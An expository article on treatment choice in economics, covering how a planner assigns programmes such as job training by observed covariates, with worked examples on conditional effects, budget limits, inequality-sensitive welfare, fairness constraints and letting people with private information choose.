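# Assigning policies to individuals by observable characteristics: treatment effects that vary, optimal rules and private information

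## The planner's problem and the terms it needs

Treatment choice is a field of economics and statistics that studies how a decision maker should assign treatments to people who respond to them differently. The treatment may be a drug, an energy rebate, a prison sentence or a school course. The decision maker, whom economists call the planner, may be a doctor, a judge or a government agency. The planner sees only some of each person's characteristics and wants to maximize average welfare.

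Suppose an agency runs a job-training programme. It knows each applicant's age, years of schooling and past earnings, but cannot observe how motivated they are. Training costs money, and some applicants would benefit far more than others. The agency has to decide whether to train everyone, no one or only some applicants, and if only some, which ones.

Real programmes look much like this. In the 1970s the National Supported Work demonstration in the United States gave people with very poor job prospects up to twelve months of training. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews four decades of research on its data. The data include each man's age, schooling, marital status, ethnic background and earnings in the two years before the programme, but not his motivation.

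### Two outcomes, of which one stays hidden

Y(1) is what an applicant would earn next year with training, and Y(0) is what the same applicant would earn without it. These are the applicant's potential outcomes, and the effect of training on that applicant is Y(1) − Y(0). Jerzy Neyman devised the notation in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s to data from outside experiments.

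Nobody can observe the difference between an applicant's two earnings figures, because the applicant either takes the course or does not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. One of his examples is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and so cannot spend the same year on the standard one. One can see both results of a light switch by flicking it on and off, provided the room stays the same in between, but an applicant who has finished a training course has changed. Holland's statistical solution is to estimate the average effect instead of the individual one. Some people supply information about Y(1) and others about Y(0), and the difference between the two means is the estimate.

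Giving each applicant just two potential outcomes also assumes that those outcomes do not depend on who else gets trained. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, point out that this assumption fails when people compete for resources. If the agency trains five hundred welders in a town with fifty vacancies, a graduate's earnings depend on how many others graduate, and Y(1) is no longer a single number. Most work on treatment choice sets such cases aside.

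### What the planner counts

Earnings alone are a poor objective for an agency that has to pay for the course. The agency needs to know how much each applicant adds to its objective under each assignment. Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2021) call this amount the person's welfare contribution in *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?*. In the simplest version, it is earnings minus the cost of treatment. If a place costs c, the contribution is W(1) = Y(1) − c for a trained applicant and W(0) = Y(0) for an untrained one. In *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, Manski (2005) applies the same benefit-and-cost form to a doctor who weighs a patient's health against the cost of care, and to a judge who weighs reoffending against the cost of a sentence.

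An agency that cares most about its poorest applicants can use the same form but replace earnings with a concave function of earnings, so that an extra dollar counts for more when a person earns little. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, note that this leaves the rest of the analysis unchanged.

A welfare contribution reflects the planner's objective, and Ida and colleagues stress that it need not match the person's own utility. An applicant may care about lost evenings or the pleasure of learning a trade, but not about what the course costs the public. This difference matters once the agency considers self-selection, which means letting applicants decide for themselves.

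### What the planner sees

Covariates, written x, are the characteristics that the agency observes before it assigns anyone. Attendance in the first month of the course may predict very well who benefits, but the agency learns it too late to use. Law or policy may also forbid the use of some characteristics, such as race or gender, so Manski lets x stand for the characteristics the planner is allowed to use. If two applicants have the same x, the agency can draw lots between them but can't tell which one would gain more.

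The average effect is the mean of W(1) − W(0) over all applicants. The conditional effect is the same mean among applicants who share the same covariates:

τ(x) = E[W(1) − W(0) | x].

In an invented example, half the applicants had no earnings last year, and training raises their welfare contribution by $3,000 on average. The other half had a job, which the course interrupts, and training lowers theirs by $1,000 on average. The average effect across all applicants is a gain of $1,000, so an agency that knows only this average trains everyone. An agency that knows both conditional effects trains only the people without earnings, which raises the gain to $1,500 per applicant and means paying for half as many places.

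An assignment rule is a function that maps covariates to a treatment. With one covariate that takes two values, the agency can choose from four rules: train everyone, train no one, train only those without earnings, or train only those with earnings. With ten groups, it can choose from 1,024. Kitagawa and Tetenov describe a rule by the set of covariate values for which people receive the treatment, for example "under thirty, with less than twelve years of school". They also allow for ethical, legal, political or logistical constraints, which usually confine a planner to a limited collection of rules called the policy class. When the agency knows every conditional effect, faces no such constraints and has enough places, the best rule is to train the groups whose conditional effect is positive.

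Private information is anything relevant to the effect of training that is not in x but is known to the applicant or to a professional who deals with the applicant. Manski and Sheshinski (2024), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, write z for these characteristics. They point out that a mandate can vary only with x, while people's own choices can vary with both x and z. Their examples include workers who know their own health when they choose a retirement age, and doctors who observe more about a patient than a clinical guideline takes into account. For training, z might be motivation, an undisclosed back injury or a cousin's offer of work, and a caseworker might notice some of this in an interview.

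The boundary between x and z is not fixed, since a good questionnaire would turn part of an applicant's motivation into a covariate. Not every hidden trait matters for assignment. If motivated people earn $4,000 more than others both with training and without it, motivation predicts earnings well but doesn't affect who should get a place.

### Learning conditional effects from data

The agency can learn about effects only from data on people who have already received training or gone without it. The propensity score is the probability that a person with given covariates received the treatment in those data. Rosenbaum and Rubin introduced the term and two conditions under which comparing treated and untreated people gives the effect of treatment.

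One condition, now usually called unconfoundedness, is that among people with the same covariates, who received the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. Suppose that past applicants enrolled on their own initiative, and that keen people enrolled more often and tend to earn more in any case. An agency that compares trained and untrained people of the same age, schooling and past earnings would then credit the course with the effect of motivation. The other condition, overlap, requires every group of people with the same covariates to contain both treated and untreated people, so that the propensity score lies strictly between zero and one. Overlap can easily fail. For example, men in the National Supported Work experiment had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, while the men in the two national surveys that researchers used for comparison had earned about $14,000 and $19,000.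 Many of the survey men have no similar participant in the data.

Researchers can check overlap in the data, but they can test unconfoundedness only indirectly because it concerns outcomes that nobody observed. Imbens and Xu recommend placebo tests, in which the analyst estimates the "effect" of training on earnings in a year before the training began, when the true effect must be zero. An estimate clearly different from zero is a sign that the groups differed in some way that x does not capture. An estimate near zero is reassuring but does not prove that unconfoundedness holds for earnings in later years.

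The unconfoundedness a study needs also depends on its purpose. An analyst estimating the effect of training on those who took it needs unconfoundedness only for earnings without training. The agency needs it for both potential outcomes, earnings with and without training, because an assignment rule may send people to the course who would not otherwise have enrolled.

A randomized trial meets both conditions by design, because a lottery decides who gets a place and the researchers know the odds. It also lets them estimate conditional effects, even if they didn't design the trial to study subgroups. A lottery among all applicants is also a lottery among the 25-year-olds with ten years of schooling and no recent earnings. Within that group, the trained and the untrained differ only by chance in motivation and other characteristics, so the difference between their mean welfare contributions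 estimates τ(x) for the group.

This works only for covariates that somebody measured. *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (Manski 2013), a conference paper from the late 1990s, considers a doctor who knows each patient's history and test results, x, but reads trial reports that give outcomes only for all subjects or for broad risk groups. The doctor therefore lacks the conditional effects that would make x useful. The trial's subjects must also resemble the people the planner will treat, an assumption that Manski adopts but calls often optimistic.

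Differences among people with the same covariates are another matter. Consider one such group, with earnings net of the cost of training. Half of the untrained earn $6,000 and half earn $10,000. Half of the trained earn $7,000 and half earn $11,000. The conditional effect is $1,000, and at least two accounts fit these figures exactly:

- Training adds $1,000 to everyone's net earnings.
- Training lifts those who would have earned $6,000 to $11,000 and drops those who would have earned $10,000 to $7,000, so that half the group gains $5,000 and half loses $3,000.

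A larger trial would not help, because both accounts predict the same data at any sample size. Under the first account, private information is worthless for assignment, but under the second, applicants could raise the gain from $1,000 to $2,500 per person by choosing for themselves, provided they knew which half they belonged to and wanted what the agency wants.

Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2016), in *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation*, generalize this point by splitting the variation in effects into a systematic part, which a linear function of the covariates explains, and an idiosyncratic remainder. A trial identifies the systematic part but only puts bounds on the remainder. The two accounts above are the extreme cases, in which people either keep their rank in the earnings order or reverse it. A trial does give some information about individual effects, but far from enough to show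 who gains. For instance, if outcomes are less spread out with treatment than without it, the people who would do well untreated must on the whole gain less.

### Three separate questions

A finding that effects are "heterogeneous" can mean any of three things, which people often confuse: that effects vary from person to person, that they vary with a characteristic the planner observes, or that the variation with the observed characteristic is large enough to change a decision.

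In the group where half gain $5,000 and half lose $3,000, effects vary widely, but no assignment rule can use this variation because the people who gain and the people who lose have the same observed characteristics, x.

Effects can vary with a covariate without changing the decision. Suppose that training yields a net gain of $3,000 for people without recent earnings and $500 for everyone else. The agency should train them all. If the cost of a place rises by $1,000, the conditional effects become $2,000 and −$500, and the agency should train only the first group. The difference between the groups is still $2,500, but the smaller effect is now negative. Manski states that observed differences in response matter for treatment choice if and only if the best treatment varies with the covariates. With a tight budget, however, the size of the effects can matter even when both are positive. If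 the agency has places for only half the applicants at the original cost, it should give priority to people without recent earnings because they gain more.

Statistical significance is a poor guide to this last question. A test may detect a difference between two groups even though both would do better with training, or miss a difference that means only one of them should be trained. Manski objects that a test's error probabilities measure at most the chance of a wrong choice, not how much harm it does. Sending a group to a course that costs each member $20 is a much smaller mistake than sending it to one that costs each member $2,000. Later work therefore judges rules by regret, the welfare a planner loses by using an estimated rule instead of the best one.

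### Where the subject came from

Economists had studied planners for decades, most famously in James Mirrlees's 1971 work on income tax, but they generally assumed that the planner knew how people would respond. In the late 1990s, Charles Manski began to ask what a planner should do with the incomplete evidence that real studies provide. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (2004), he considered a planner who has only a sample from a randomized experiment, and studied when that planner should use more covariates and when fewer. Biostatisticians worked in parallel on individualized treatment rules for patients. Kitagawa and Tetenov then developed empirical welfare maximization, in which the planner searches a policy class for the rule with the highest estimated welfare. Over the same years, machine-learning methods such as causal forests, which combine many decision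 trees, made it practical to estimate effects conditional on many covariates.

Later evidence is of several kinds. Theoretical work shows which rule is best when the treatment effects are known, and when people's own knowledge can lead to better assignments than that rule. Statistical results put limits on how much a planner can lose by working from a sample. Researchers have reanalysed completed trials to estimate what targeting would have achieved, and have run new experiments in which some participants choose their own treatment. Observational studies examine who selects into treatment when it is not assigned at random, and studies of existing programmes show how professionals and clients behave once a rule is in force.

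## Theory: the best rule when effects are known

An agency that knew every conditional effect exactly could work out its best rule with simple algebra. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, calls a planner with this knowledge an oracle. No real agency knows this much, but the oracle's rule is the benchmark for measuring regret.

### One group at a time

Let P(x) be the share of the population with covariates x. Let d(x) equal 1 if the agency trains the people in that group and 0 if it does not. Average welfare under the rule d is

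V(d) = E[W(0)] + Σ P(x) d(x) τ(x),

where the sum runs over all groups. The term E[W(0)] is average welfare when nobody gets training, and no rule can change it. Every term in the sum contains the decision for one group only, so the agency maximizes the total by making each term as large as it can. It should set d(x) = 1 where τ(x) is positive and d(x) = 0 where τ(x) is negative. Because W already subtracts the cost of a place, this means training a group whenever its average benefit exceeds its cost.

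Drawing lots within a group can't improve on this. If the agency trains a share s of the group, the group's term becomes P(x) s τ(x). This is linear in s, so no share gives a higher value than training everyone in the group or no one.

Manski derives the rule for any number of treatments. The planner gives each group the treatment t with the highest conditional mean, E[W(t) | x]. With more than two options, the planner has to compare each treatment with all the others, not only with no treatment. If a course adds $400 net for some group and help with job search adds $450, the agency should offer that group help with job search, even though the course is better than nothing.

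Manski calls the rule separable, meaning that the best treatment for one group does not depend on any other group's situation. Separability requires that one person's outcome does not depend on other people's treatment, that the planner can combine any choice for one group with any choice for another, and that welfare is an average. A fixed budget violates the second requirement, and a concern for inequality usually violates the third.

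### What a covariate is worth

Suppose training costs $200 per person. Group A, 40% of applicants, gains $600 on average before costs, and group B, the other 60%, gains $100. An agency that cannot tell the groups apart does best to train everyone, which yields 0.4 × $600 + 0.6 × $100 − $200 = $100 per applicant. An agency that can tell them apart trains only A and gets 0.4 × ($600 − $200) = $160 per applicant. Observing the covariate is therefore worth $60 per applicant, which is what the first agency loses by training group B at a net loss of $100 each.

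In general, the value of observing x is the mean of the maxima minus the maximum of the means:

E[ max over t of E[W(t) | x] ] − max over t of E[W(t)].

If B gained $250 instead of $100, the effects would still differ greatly, but both groups would gain more than the cost of training. Both agencies would train everyone and get $190 per person, and the covariate would be worth nothing because it would change nobody's treatment.

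The cost of treatment matters as much as the difference in effects. In the original example the gap between the groups is always $500, yet the value of the covariate rises and falls with the price of a place:

| Cost of a place | Best without the covariate | Best with it | Value per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | train everyone | train everyone | $0 |
| $200 | train everyone | train A only | $60 |
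| $300 | either | train A only | $120 |
| $400 | train no one | train A only | $80 |
| $650 | train no one | train no one | $0 |

The covariate is most valuable when training costs $300, the average benefit across all applicants. At that price, an agency without the covariate is indifferent between training everyone and training no one. When a treatment is very cheap or very expensive relative to its benefits, even large differences between groups are of little use.

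Manski interprets the value of a covariate as the most a planner should pay to observe it. If each place costs $200, an interview that sorts applicants into A and B is worth conducting at $50 per applicant but not at $70.

For an oracle this value is never negative, even when the planner already has other covariates, because a planner who knows the conditional effects can always ignore the new one. This reasoning fails for a planner who does not know the effects, as Manski shows by considering the worst rule such a planner might choose. Without the covariate, the agency's worst rule is to train no one and gain nothing. With it, the agency might train only group B and lose $60 per head. More detail therefore gives an uninformed planner more ways to go wrong, and a planner with a small sample faces a milder form of the same problem.

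### A limited budget

Under a fixed budget, money spent on one group is no longer available for another, so the planner cannot decide group by group. Let b(x) be the average benefit of treating a person with covariates x, before costs, and c(x) the average cost. The planner wants to maximize Σ P(x) d(x) b(x) while keeping Σ P(x) d(x) c(x) within a budget of K per head of population. The standard method is to put a price λ on each dollar of budget and treat a group when b(x) − λc(x) is positive, or equivalently when

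b(x) / c(x) > λ.

The right λ, called the shadow price, is the one at which spending exhausts the budget. It equals the extra benefit that one more dollar would bring. The planner ranks groups by benefit per dollar and works down the list until the money runs out, drawing lots in the last group if there is too little for all its members. No other allocation does better. If a group with a lower ratio received money while people with a higher ratio went without, moving a dollar to those people would raise the total benefit.

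Suppose the training agency has $40 per applicant, enough to train 20% of them. Training yields $3 of benefit per dollar in group A and 50 cents in group B. All the places go to A, where a lottery gives places to half the members. The shadow price of the budget is 3. Once the budget reaches $80 per applicant, everyone in A has a place, and another dollar would yield only 50 cents of benefit in B. If the agency can get $1 of benefit per dollar by spending the money elsewhere, it should stop there. If it would lose any unspent money, it should use what is left to train members of B.

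When every place costs the same, the budget fixes the number of places, and the planner fills them in order of effect. Debopam Bhattacharya and Pascaline Dupas analysed this case in 2012. *Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Sun, Munro and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to costs that vary between people and that the planner cannot know in advance. The same mathematics applies to one of the paper's examples, a hospital with too few intensive-care beds, where the scarce resource is bed-days. Some patients recover slowly. Admission raises their chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and they stay for 20 days. Others gain only 5 points but stay for 5 days. With 100 beds, the hospital can admit 5 slow-recovering patients a day and save 0.5 lives a day on average, or admit 20 fast-recovering patients a day and save 1. Ranking patients by effect alone would therefore halve the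 number of lives saved.

Sun and colleagues show that when costs are uncertain, the planner should divide a group's average benefit by its average cost, not average each person's ratio of benefit to cost. In an invented example, everyone in one group gains $100, but half cost $10 to treat and half cost $190. Their individual ratios are 10 and about 0.5, which average above 5. The planner has to pay for both halves, though, so a dollar spent on the group returns only $1. A second group, in which everyone gains $200 at a cost of $100, has an average ratio of 2 but returns twice as much per dollar.

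In *Using the MVPF to Allocate Treatment Under Imperfect Compliance and Supply-Side Constraints*, Dalla-Zuanna and Liu (2025) apply a threshold of this kind to the marginal value of public funds, the benefit to recipients per dollar of net cost to the government. Using experimental data on Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor children, they find that prioritising high-value groups under a tight budget can double the programme's social benefits compared with random assignment. Random assignment is an easy benchmark to beat, however, because it uses no information about the children.

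Under any of these rules, serving the people with the worst prospects first gets the most from a budget only if they also gain the most per dollar.

### When welfare is not an average

The average outcome for a population is a weighted sum of its groups' averages, so a planner who maximizes it needs only each group's mean outcome under each treatment. How outcomes vary within a group doesn't matter. In the earlier example, training either raises everyone's earnings by $1,000 or raises half the group's earnings by $5,000 and lowers the other half's by $3,000. The average gain is $1,000 in both cases, so an agency that must assign everyone in the group alike trains them without needing to know which case is true.

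The same holds for a planner who averages a concave function of income, an extension that Ai, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare*, call "only superficial". Such a planner can express the same concern for inequality as a sum of utilities or as the income that, if everyone had it, would be just as good for society. These two measures rank known income distributions identically, but *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) notes that the choice between such representations can change the ranking of treatments when their effects are uncertain.

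**Inequality.** Conditional means are no longer enough when a person's weight depends on their rank in the population. *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2018) studies welfare functions of this kind. The best known is average income multiplied by one minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality. This equals a weighted average of incomes, with weights that fall steadily from 2 for the poorest person to 0 for the richest.

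Under such a function, the right choice for one group can depend on the treatment of another. Suppose groups C and D each make up half the population, and ignore the cost of training. Everyone in C earns $5,000 without training and $20,000 with it. Everyone in D earns $10,000 without training, but with it half of them earn $6,000 and half earn $16,000. Training raises the mean in D by $1,000, so a planner who maximizes average income trains D whatever happens to C. Gini welfare gives a different answer:

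| | D without training | D with training |
|---|---|---|
| C with training | $12,500 | $12,625 |
| C without training | $6,250 | $5,875 |

If C gets training, D is the poorer half of the population, and the losers and winners within D have fairly similar weights. If C does not get training, D is the richer half and its losers have three times the weight of its winners, so the planner should not train D.

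Kitagawa and Tetenov find no simple formula for the best rule in such cases, even when the planner knows the distribution of outcomes for every group under both treatments. But they prove that the planner never needs to use a lottery to assign treatment among people with the same covariates, which greatly reduces the number of rules to search. They motivate the problem by assuming that the government cannot redistribute income after treatment. Where taxes and transfers work well, the case for maximizing total income is much stronger, since the government can compensate the losers afterwards.

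Some criteria depend only on the bottom of the distribution. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) proposes one that averages outcomes among the worst-off fraction α of the population. Transferring money from someone above the cut-off to someone below it raises this average, but transfers among people below the cut-off do not. Ai and colleagues suggest a similar measure for hospital readmissions, where a few patients account for a large share of the days spent back in hospital. A health agency might reasonably care more about those patients than about the average.

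**How many people gain.** Planners may also object to averages because a few large gains can outweigh many losses. If one person in ten gains $20,000 from a course and the other nine lose $1,000 each, the mean effect is a gain of $1,100, so the average-welfare rule sends everyone on the course even though it harms 90% of them. *Policy Learning with Distributional Welfare* (Cui and Han, 2024) proposes treating a group only if a chosen quantile of its members' individual effects is not negative. With the median, the planner treats when at least half the group gains, as a majority vote would if everyone voted by their own gain. With a lower quantile, the planner treats only if a larger share gains, which Cui and Han call prudent.

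The median also has a weakness, because it doesn't reflect how much people gain or lose. A vaccine that saves one person in ten from death and gives the other nine a sore arm would lose a majority vote, but a planner who compares average effects would choose it. Which criterion is better depends on whether the planner thinks a large gain to one person can make up for small losses to others, which data can't settle.

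A more practical difficulty is that even a perfect trial does not reveal the quantiles of individual effects. In the earlier example, two accounts of the same group fit the same trial data. A prudent planner who looks at the 25th percentile of individual effects would see a gain of $1,000 under one account and a loss of $3,000 under the other. Subtracting the 25th percentile of untrained earnings ($6,000) from the 25th percentile of trained earnings ($7,000) gives $1,000 under both accounts, but that subtraction may compare two different people.

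Cui and Han respond by minimizing the worst-case regret over all accounts that fit the data. In this group, training everyone risks a regret of $3,000, measured by the planner's chosen quantile, while training no one risks $1,000. A planner who must treat everyone alike should therefore train no one. A planner who can use a lottery does better by training a random quarter of the group, which cuts the worst-case regret to $750 per person. The lottery hedges against the planner's uncertainty about the effects, so it has no use when the effects are known.

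The bounds are often too wide to help without extra assumptions. The most plausible one for earnings is that people who would do well with training tend to do well without it too. If the individual effects are symmetrically distributed, the median equals the mean, so the median rule is the same as the average-welfare rule. Cui and Han see their criterion partly as a check on decisions based on averages, and this seems its most realistic use. If the two rules disagree, a few extreme effects may be driving the average.

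### Characteristics the planner may not use

Many people object to using race, gender or nationality to decide who gets a treatment, even if effects differ between those groups. In the theory, banning the use of such a covariate lowers average welfare by the mean of the maxima with the covariate minus the mean of the maxima without it. If the law forbids the training agency to distinguish A from B, and the agency observes nothing else, the ban costs $60 per person.

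Usually the agency does observe something else. Suppose it may use an applicant's district, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in the north. The best permitted rule is to train everyone in the north and no one in the south. It yields 0.32 × $400 − 0.12 × $100 = $116 per head, so the ban now costs $44 per head. The agency still trains 80% of A and 20% of B without looking at anyone's group, so the ban reduces welfare and leaves the two groups far from equally treated.

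Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, make this objection to simply dropping sensitive characteristics. They require treatment to be statistically independent of the sensitive characteristic, so that the same share of each group gets each treatment. In the example, the agency could then do no better than train everyone, at the full cost of $60. The cost is smaller when effects also vary within each group, because the agency can train the people in each group who gain most.

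To select the same share of each group, Bearth and colleagues replace each characteristic with a person's rank within their own group. A cut-off at the lowest third of past earnings then selects a third of each group, even if one group earns far more than the other. When a rule combines several characteristics, adjusting them one at a time does not guarantee exactly equal shares. The method also requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and the cut-offs in dollars differ between groups. A law that prohibits any use of group membership would seem to rule this method out, and it can be impossible to achieve equal shares without using group membership.

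Equal shares are not always sensible, either. Bearth and colleagues give the example of local-language courses for unemployed people. Sending equal proportions of natives and foreigners would waste the natives' time and could prolong their unemployment. Another standard is to make outcomes more equal, which allows unequal shares where they help.

The general objection to the welfare calculation is that average welfare leaves out something people value. A planner who cares about equal access to a programme can reasonably accept lower average welfare to get it, and in some places the law requires this. The size of the reduction is an empirical matter. In Swiss data on job programmes for the unemployed, Bearth and colleagues found that fairness could improve substantially with only a small fall in average employment chances. Some people gained and others lost from the change, mostly among those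 already in a weak position in the labour market. This is only one application, and the average could fall much more where effects differ sharply by group.

### How large the gain could be

None of these quantities can be calculated from theory alone. Manski uses the Perry Preschool Project to illustrate how little one can infer about the gain from targeting without data on covariates. The project began in 1962 in Ypsilanti, Michigan, where it picked black children from poor families at random and provided them with intensive schooling and social services. By age 19, 67% of them had graduated from high school, against 49% of a control group. Suppose a social worker wants to maximize the graduation rate, ignores costs, and observes a trait that half the children have. The published results do not give graduation rates by this trait.

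Under Manski's bounds, a rule that sends only the children with the trait to the preschool could produce any graduation rate from 17% to 99%. The rate would reach 99% only if all children with the trait graduated with the programme and none without it, while 98% of the others graduated without it and only 34% with it. This pattern is implausible, but it fits both published rates exactly. If the programme raises graduation in both halves, the best rule is to enrol everyone, and using the trait adds nothing. The value of using the trait therefore lies between 0 and 32 percentage points. Narrowing that range requires either graduation rates for each half or assumptions about whom the programme could harm.

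## Theory: when people know more than the planner

An agency that knows every conditional effect may still know less than its applicants, who also have private information, z. Manski and Sheshinski therefore compare letting people with the same x choose their treatment with imposing a mandate, which gives them all the same treatment. Excluding a whole group is a mandate, as is compulsory training. Public pensions offer examples of both approaches. American workers may claim a reduced pension from age 62, while British workers must wait until the State Pension Age.

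### What private information is worth

In the training example, enrolling group B loses $100 per member after costs, so the best mandate excludes the group. Suppose a third of the group would gain $300 each after costs and two thirds would lose $300 each. The agency can't tell these people apart, but they know whether they would gain or lose. If everyone chooses correctly, only those who would gain enrol, and the group gains an average of $100 per member instead of nothing.

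In general, let τ(x, z) be the average effect among people who share both x and z. Compared with training no one, the best mandate yields max(0, τ(x)), and perfect choice yields E[max(0, τ(x, z)) | x]. When the best mandate is exclusion, the difference between the two is

P(τ(x, z) > 0 | x) × E[τ(x, z) | τ(x, z) > 0, x].

People who would lose from training go without it under either arrangement, so they don't affect the comparison. The difference between the two arrangements is the share of people whose best treatment differs from the mandate, multiplied by their average gain from getting that treatment.

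The same reasoning applies when the best mandate is to train everyone. Suppose that group A's average net gain of $400 comes from 90% of members who gain $500 and 10% who lose $500. If members choose perfectly, the 10% stay away, which raises the average gain by 0.1 × $500 = $50 per member compared with compulsory training.

This is again the value of a covariate, here z. It is never negative, so no mandate based on x can do better than perfect choice. When people choose correctly, the planner gets the full benefit of observing z without collecting it.

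People don't need to know their own effect for certain. In Manski and Sheshinski's model, z only helps predict an uncertain outcome, such as whether a student would pass a harder mathematics course. In the training example, suppose applicants gain $600 net if they finish the course and lose $600 if they drop out. Training is then worthwhile for anyone with a better than even chance of finishing. If a third of group B has a 75% chance and the rest have a 25% chance, their expected effects are +$300 and −$300, as in the original example. The agency knows only the group's average chance of 42%, which is too low to justify training.

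### When people choose wrongly

Suppose each member of group B makes the better choice with probability q. Those who would gain enrol with probability q, and those who would lose enrol by mistake with probability 1 − q. Choice then yields

(1/3) × $300 × q − (2/3) × $300 × (1 − q) = 300q − 200

dollars per member. This beats exclusion only if q exceeds two thirds. At q = 0.8 the group gains $40 per member, and at q = 0.6 it loses $20.

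For any group, let G be the share of people who would gain from treatment times their average gain, and L the share who would lose times their average loss. Choice yields qG − (1 − q)L, and it beats the better of the two mandates when

q > max(G, L) / (G + L).

This threshold is never below one half. It equals one half when gains and losses balance, so the planner has no reason to prefer either mandate. In group A, where G is $450 and L is $50, people have to choose correctly more than 90% of the time for choice to improve on the mandate. The better a mandate suits a group, the more reliable its members' choices have to be.

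Manski and Sheshinski prove a related result for any number of options. If people's choices are unrelated to what they would gain, the best mandate does at least as well as letting them choose.

A single probability q does not distinguish between failing to enrol when one would gain and enrolling when one would lose. If the members of group B who would gain enrol at rate g and the others at rate l, choice yields 100g − 200l. Choice therefore beats exclusion whenever g is more than twice l, even if most of those who would gain fail to enrol.

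The enrolment procedure can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose that a fraction α of group B chooses correctly and the rest do nothing. If people have to apply for a place, the rest stay out and choice yields 100α, which is better than exclusion for any α above zero. If the agency enrols everyone who doesn't object, the rest end up on the course and choice yields 200α − 100, which is better than exclusion only if more than half the group chooses correctly. In group A, where most people gain, automatic enrolment is safer.

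How much people lose by their mistakes matters as much as how often they make them. At q = 5/6, choice in group B yields $50 per member. Suppose that half of the people who would lose from training would lose $580 and the other half $20, which leaves the average loss at $300. If half of those who would lose $20 choose wrongly and everyone else chooses correctly, the error rate is still one in six, but choice yields about $97 per member.

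Manski and Sheshinski complain that behavioural economists have done much more to document people's errors than to measure the resulting loss of welfare. Their example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1981 experiment on responses to a disease. People's choices changed greatly with the wording of the options, but every option had the same expected result, with 200 people surviving and 400 dying. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors therefore loses no welfare by switching between options.

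A mistaken belief about the chance of finishing the course does harm only when it puts an applicant on the wrong side of the 50% threshold, and the harm depends on how far the true chance lies from that threshold. An applicant with a 75% chance who feels certain to finish overestimates by 25 percentage points but is still right to enrol. An applicant with a 48% chance who believes it is 52% overestimates by only 4 points but wrongly enrols, at an expected cost of $24.

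Large errors in the same direction are more dangerous because they can move most of a group across the threshold together. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that pawnshop customers in Mexico City put their chance of reclaiming their valuables at 92% on average, but only 54% of those with the standard contract avoided default. A contract with required monthly payments lowered borrowers' financial costs by 19% on average, yet only 11% chose it when given the choice. DiTraglia and colleagues could not establish that overconfidence was the cause, but it is a natural explanation, since people who feel sure of repaying see no need for help.

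### When people want something else

People can also make choices that are good for themselves but bad for the planner's goal of raising welfare. Ida and colleagues stress that the argument for choice over a mandate relies on people's own objectives being aligned with their contribution to welfare. A common reason for misalignment is that people do not pay the full cost of their treatment.

With the figures used so far, a free course does not cause this problem in group B. The members who lose $300 net would turn down a free place, because they would earn $100 less after the course even before subtracting its $200 cost. But suppose instead that a third of the group would earn $260 more after training and the rest $20 more, so that the average benefit is still $100. Everyone would then correctly judge that they gain from a free place, although only the first third would gain more than the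 agency spends on them. Letting members choose would have the same result as compulsory training, a loss of $100 per member.

A $200 fee would align the applicants' aims with the agency's. Only the people who gain $260 would enrol, provided they could afford the fee before their earnings rose, and the net gain would be $20 per member of the group. The same mismatch can arise in the Japanese electricity programme that Ida and colleagues studied, where a household may join to collect a rebate but save too little power to cover the cost of including it.

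Aims can diverge in the other direction too. A parent may turn down a course that would raise their earnings because it takes up their evenings. An agency that counts only earnings will record a loss of welfare. If it also counted the value of the evenings, it might find no loss, which would mean its measure was at fault rather than the parent's choice.

We can't tell from the choice alone which of these explanations is right. Manski and Sheshinski point out that even a perfectly rational person's choice shows only that the chosen option was at least as good as the alternatives. If people may also err, many combinations of preferences and mistakes could explain the same behaviour. The explanation matters for policy, because better information may correct a mistaken belief but won't lead anyone to give up a free place that is worth $20 to them.

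### Treat, do not treat or let people choose

Ida, Ishihara and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing Who Chooses*, add self-selection as a third option, so the planner can treat some groups, exclude others and let the rest decide. Let W(S) be a person's welfare contribution when they are free to choose. For each x, the planner compares E[W(1) | x], E[W(0) | x] and E[W(S) | x] and picks the option with the highest mean.

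To explain what decides this comparison, Ida and colleagues divide each group into takers, who would take the treatment if offered the choice, and non-takers, who would not. Let p(x) be the share of takers, and let τ₁(x) and τ₀(x) be the average effects of treatment among takers and non-takers. Assume that a person responds to a treatment in the same way whether they chose it or the planner assigned it. Then letting people choose instead of excluding them changes only what happens to the takers:

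E[W(S) − W(0) | x] = p(x) τ₁(x).

Making the treatment compulsory instead of optional changes only what happens to the non-takers:

E[W(1) − W(S) | x] = (1 − p(x)) τ₀(x).

Choice is therefore better than exclusion if the takers gain on average, and better than compulsory treatment if the non-takers would lose on average. In a group that contains both kinds of people, there are four possible cases, leaving ties aside:

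| Average effect among takers | Average effect among non-takers | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | let people choose |
| positive | positive | treat everyone |
| negative | negative | treat no one |
| negative | positive | the mandate with the higher mean |

In the last case, treatment on average harms the people who would choose it and would benefit those who would decline it, so choice is worse than either mandate. The planner should then require treatment if the overall conditional effect, τ(x) = p(x) τ₁(x) + (1 − p(x)) τ₀(x), is positive and forbid it if the effect is negative.

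When the members of group B choose correctly 80% of the time, 40% of them are takers. Two thirds of the takers gain $300 and one third lose $300, for an average gain of $100. The non-takers would lose $233 on average if treated. The agency should let the group choose, which yields 0.4 × $100 = $40 per member, as before.

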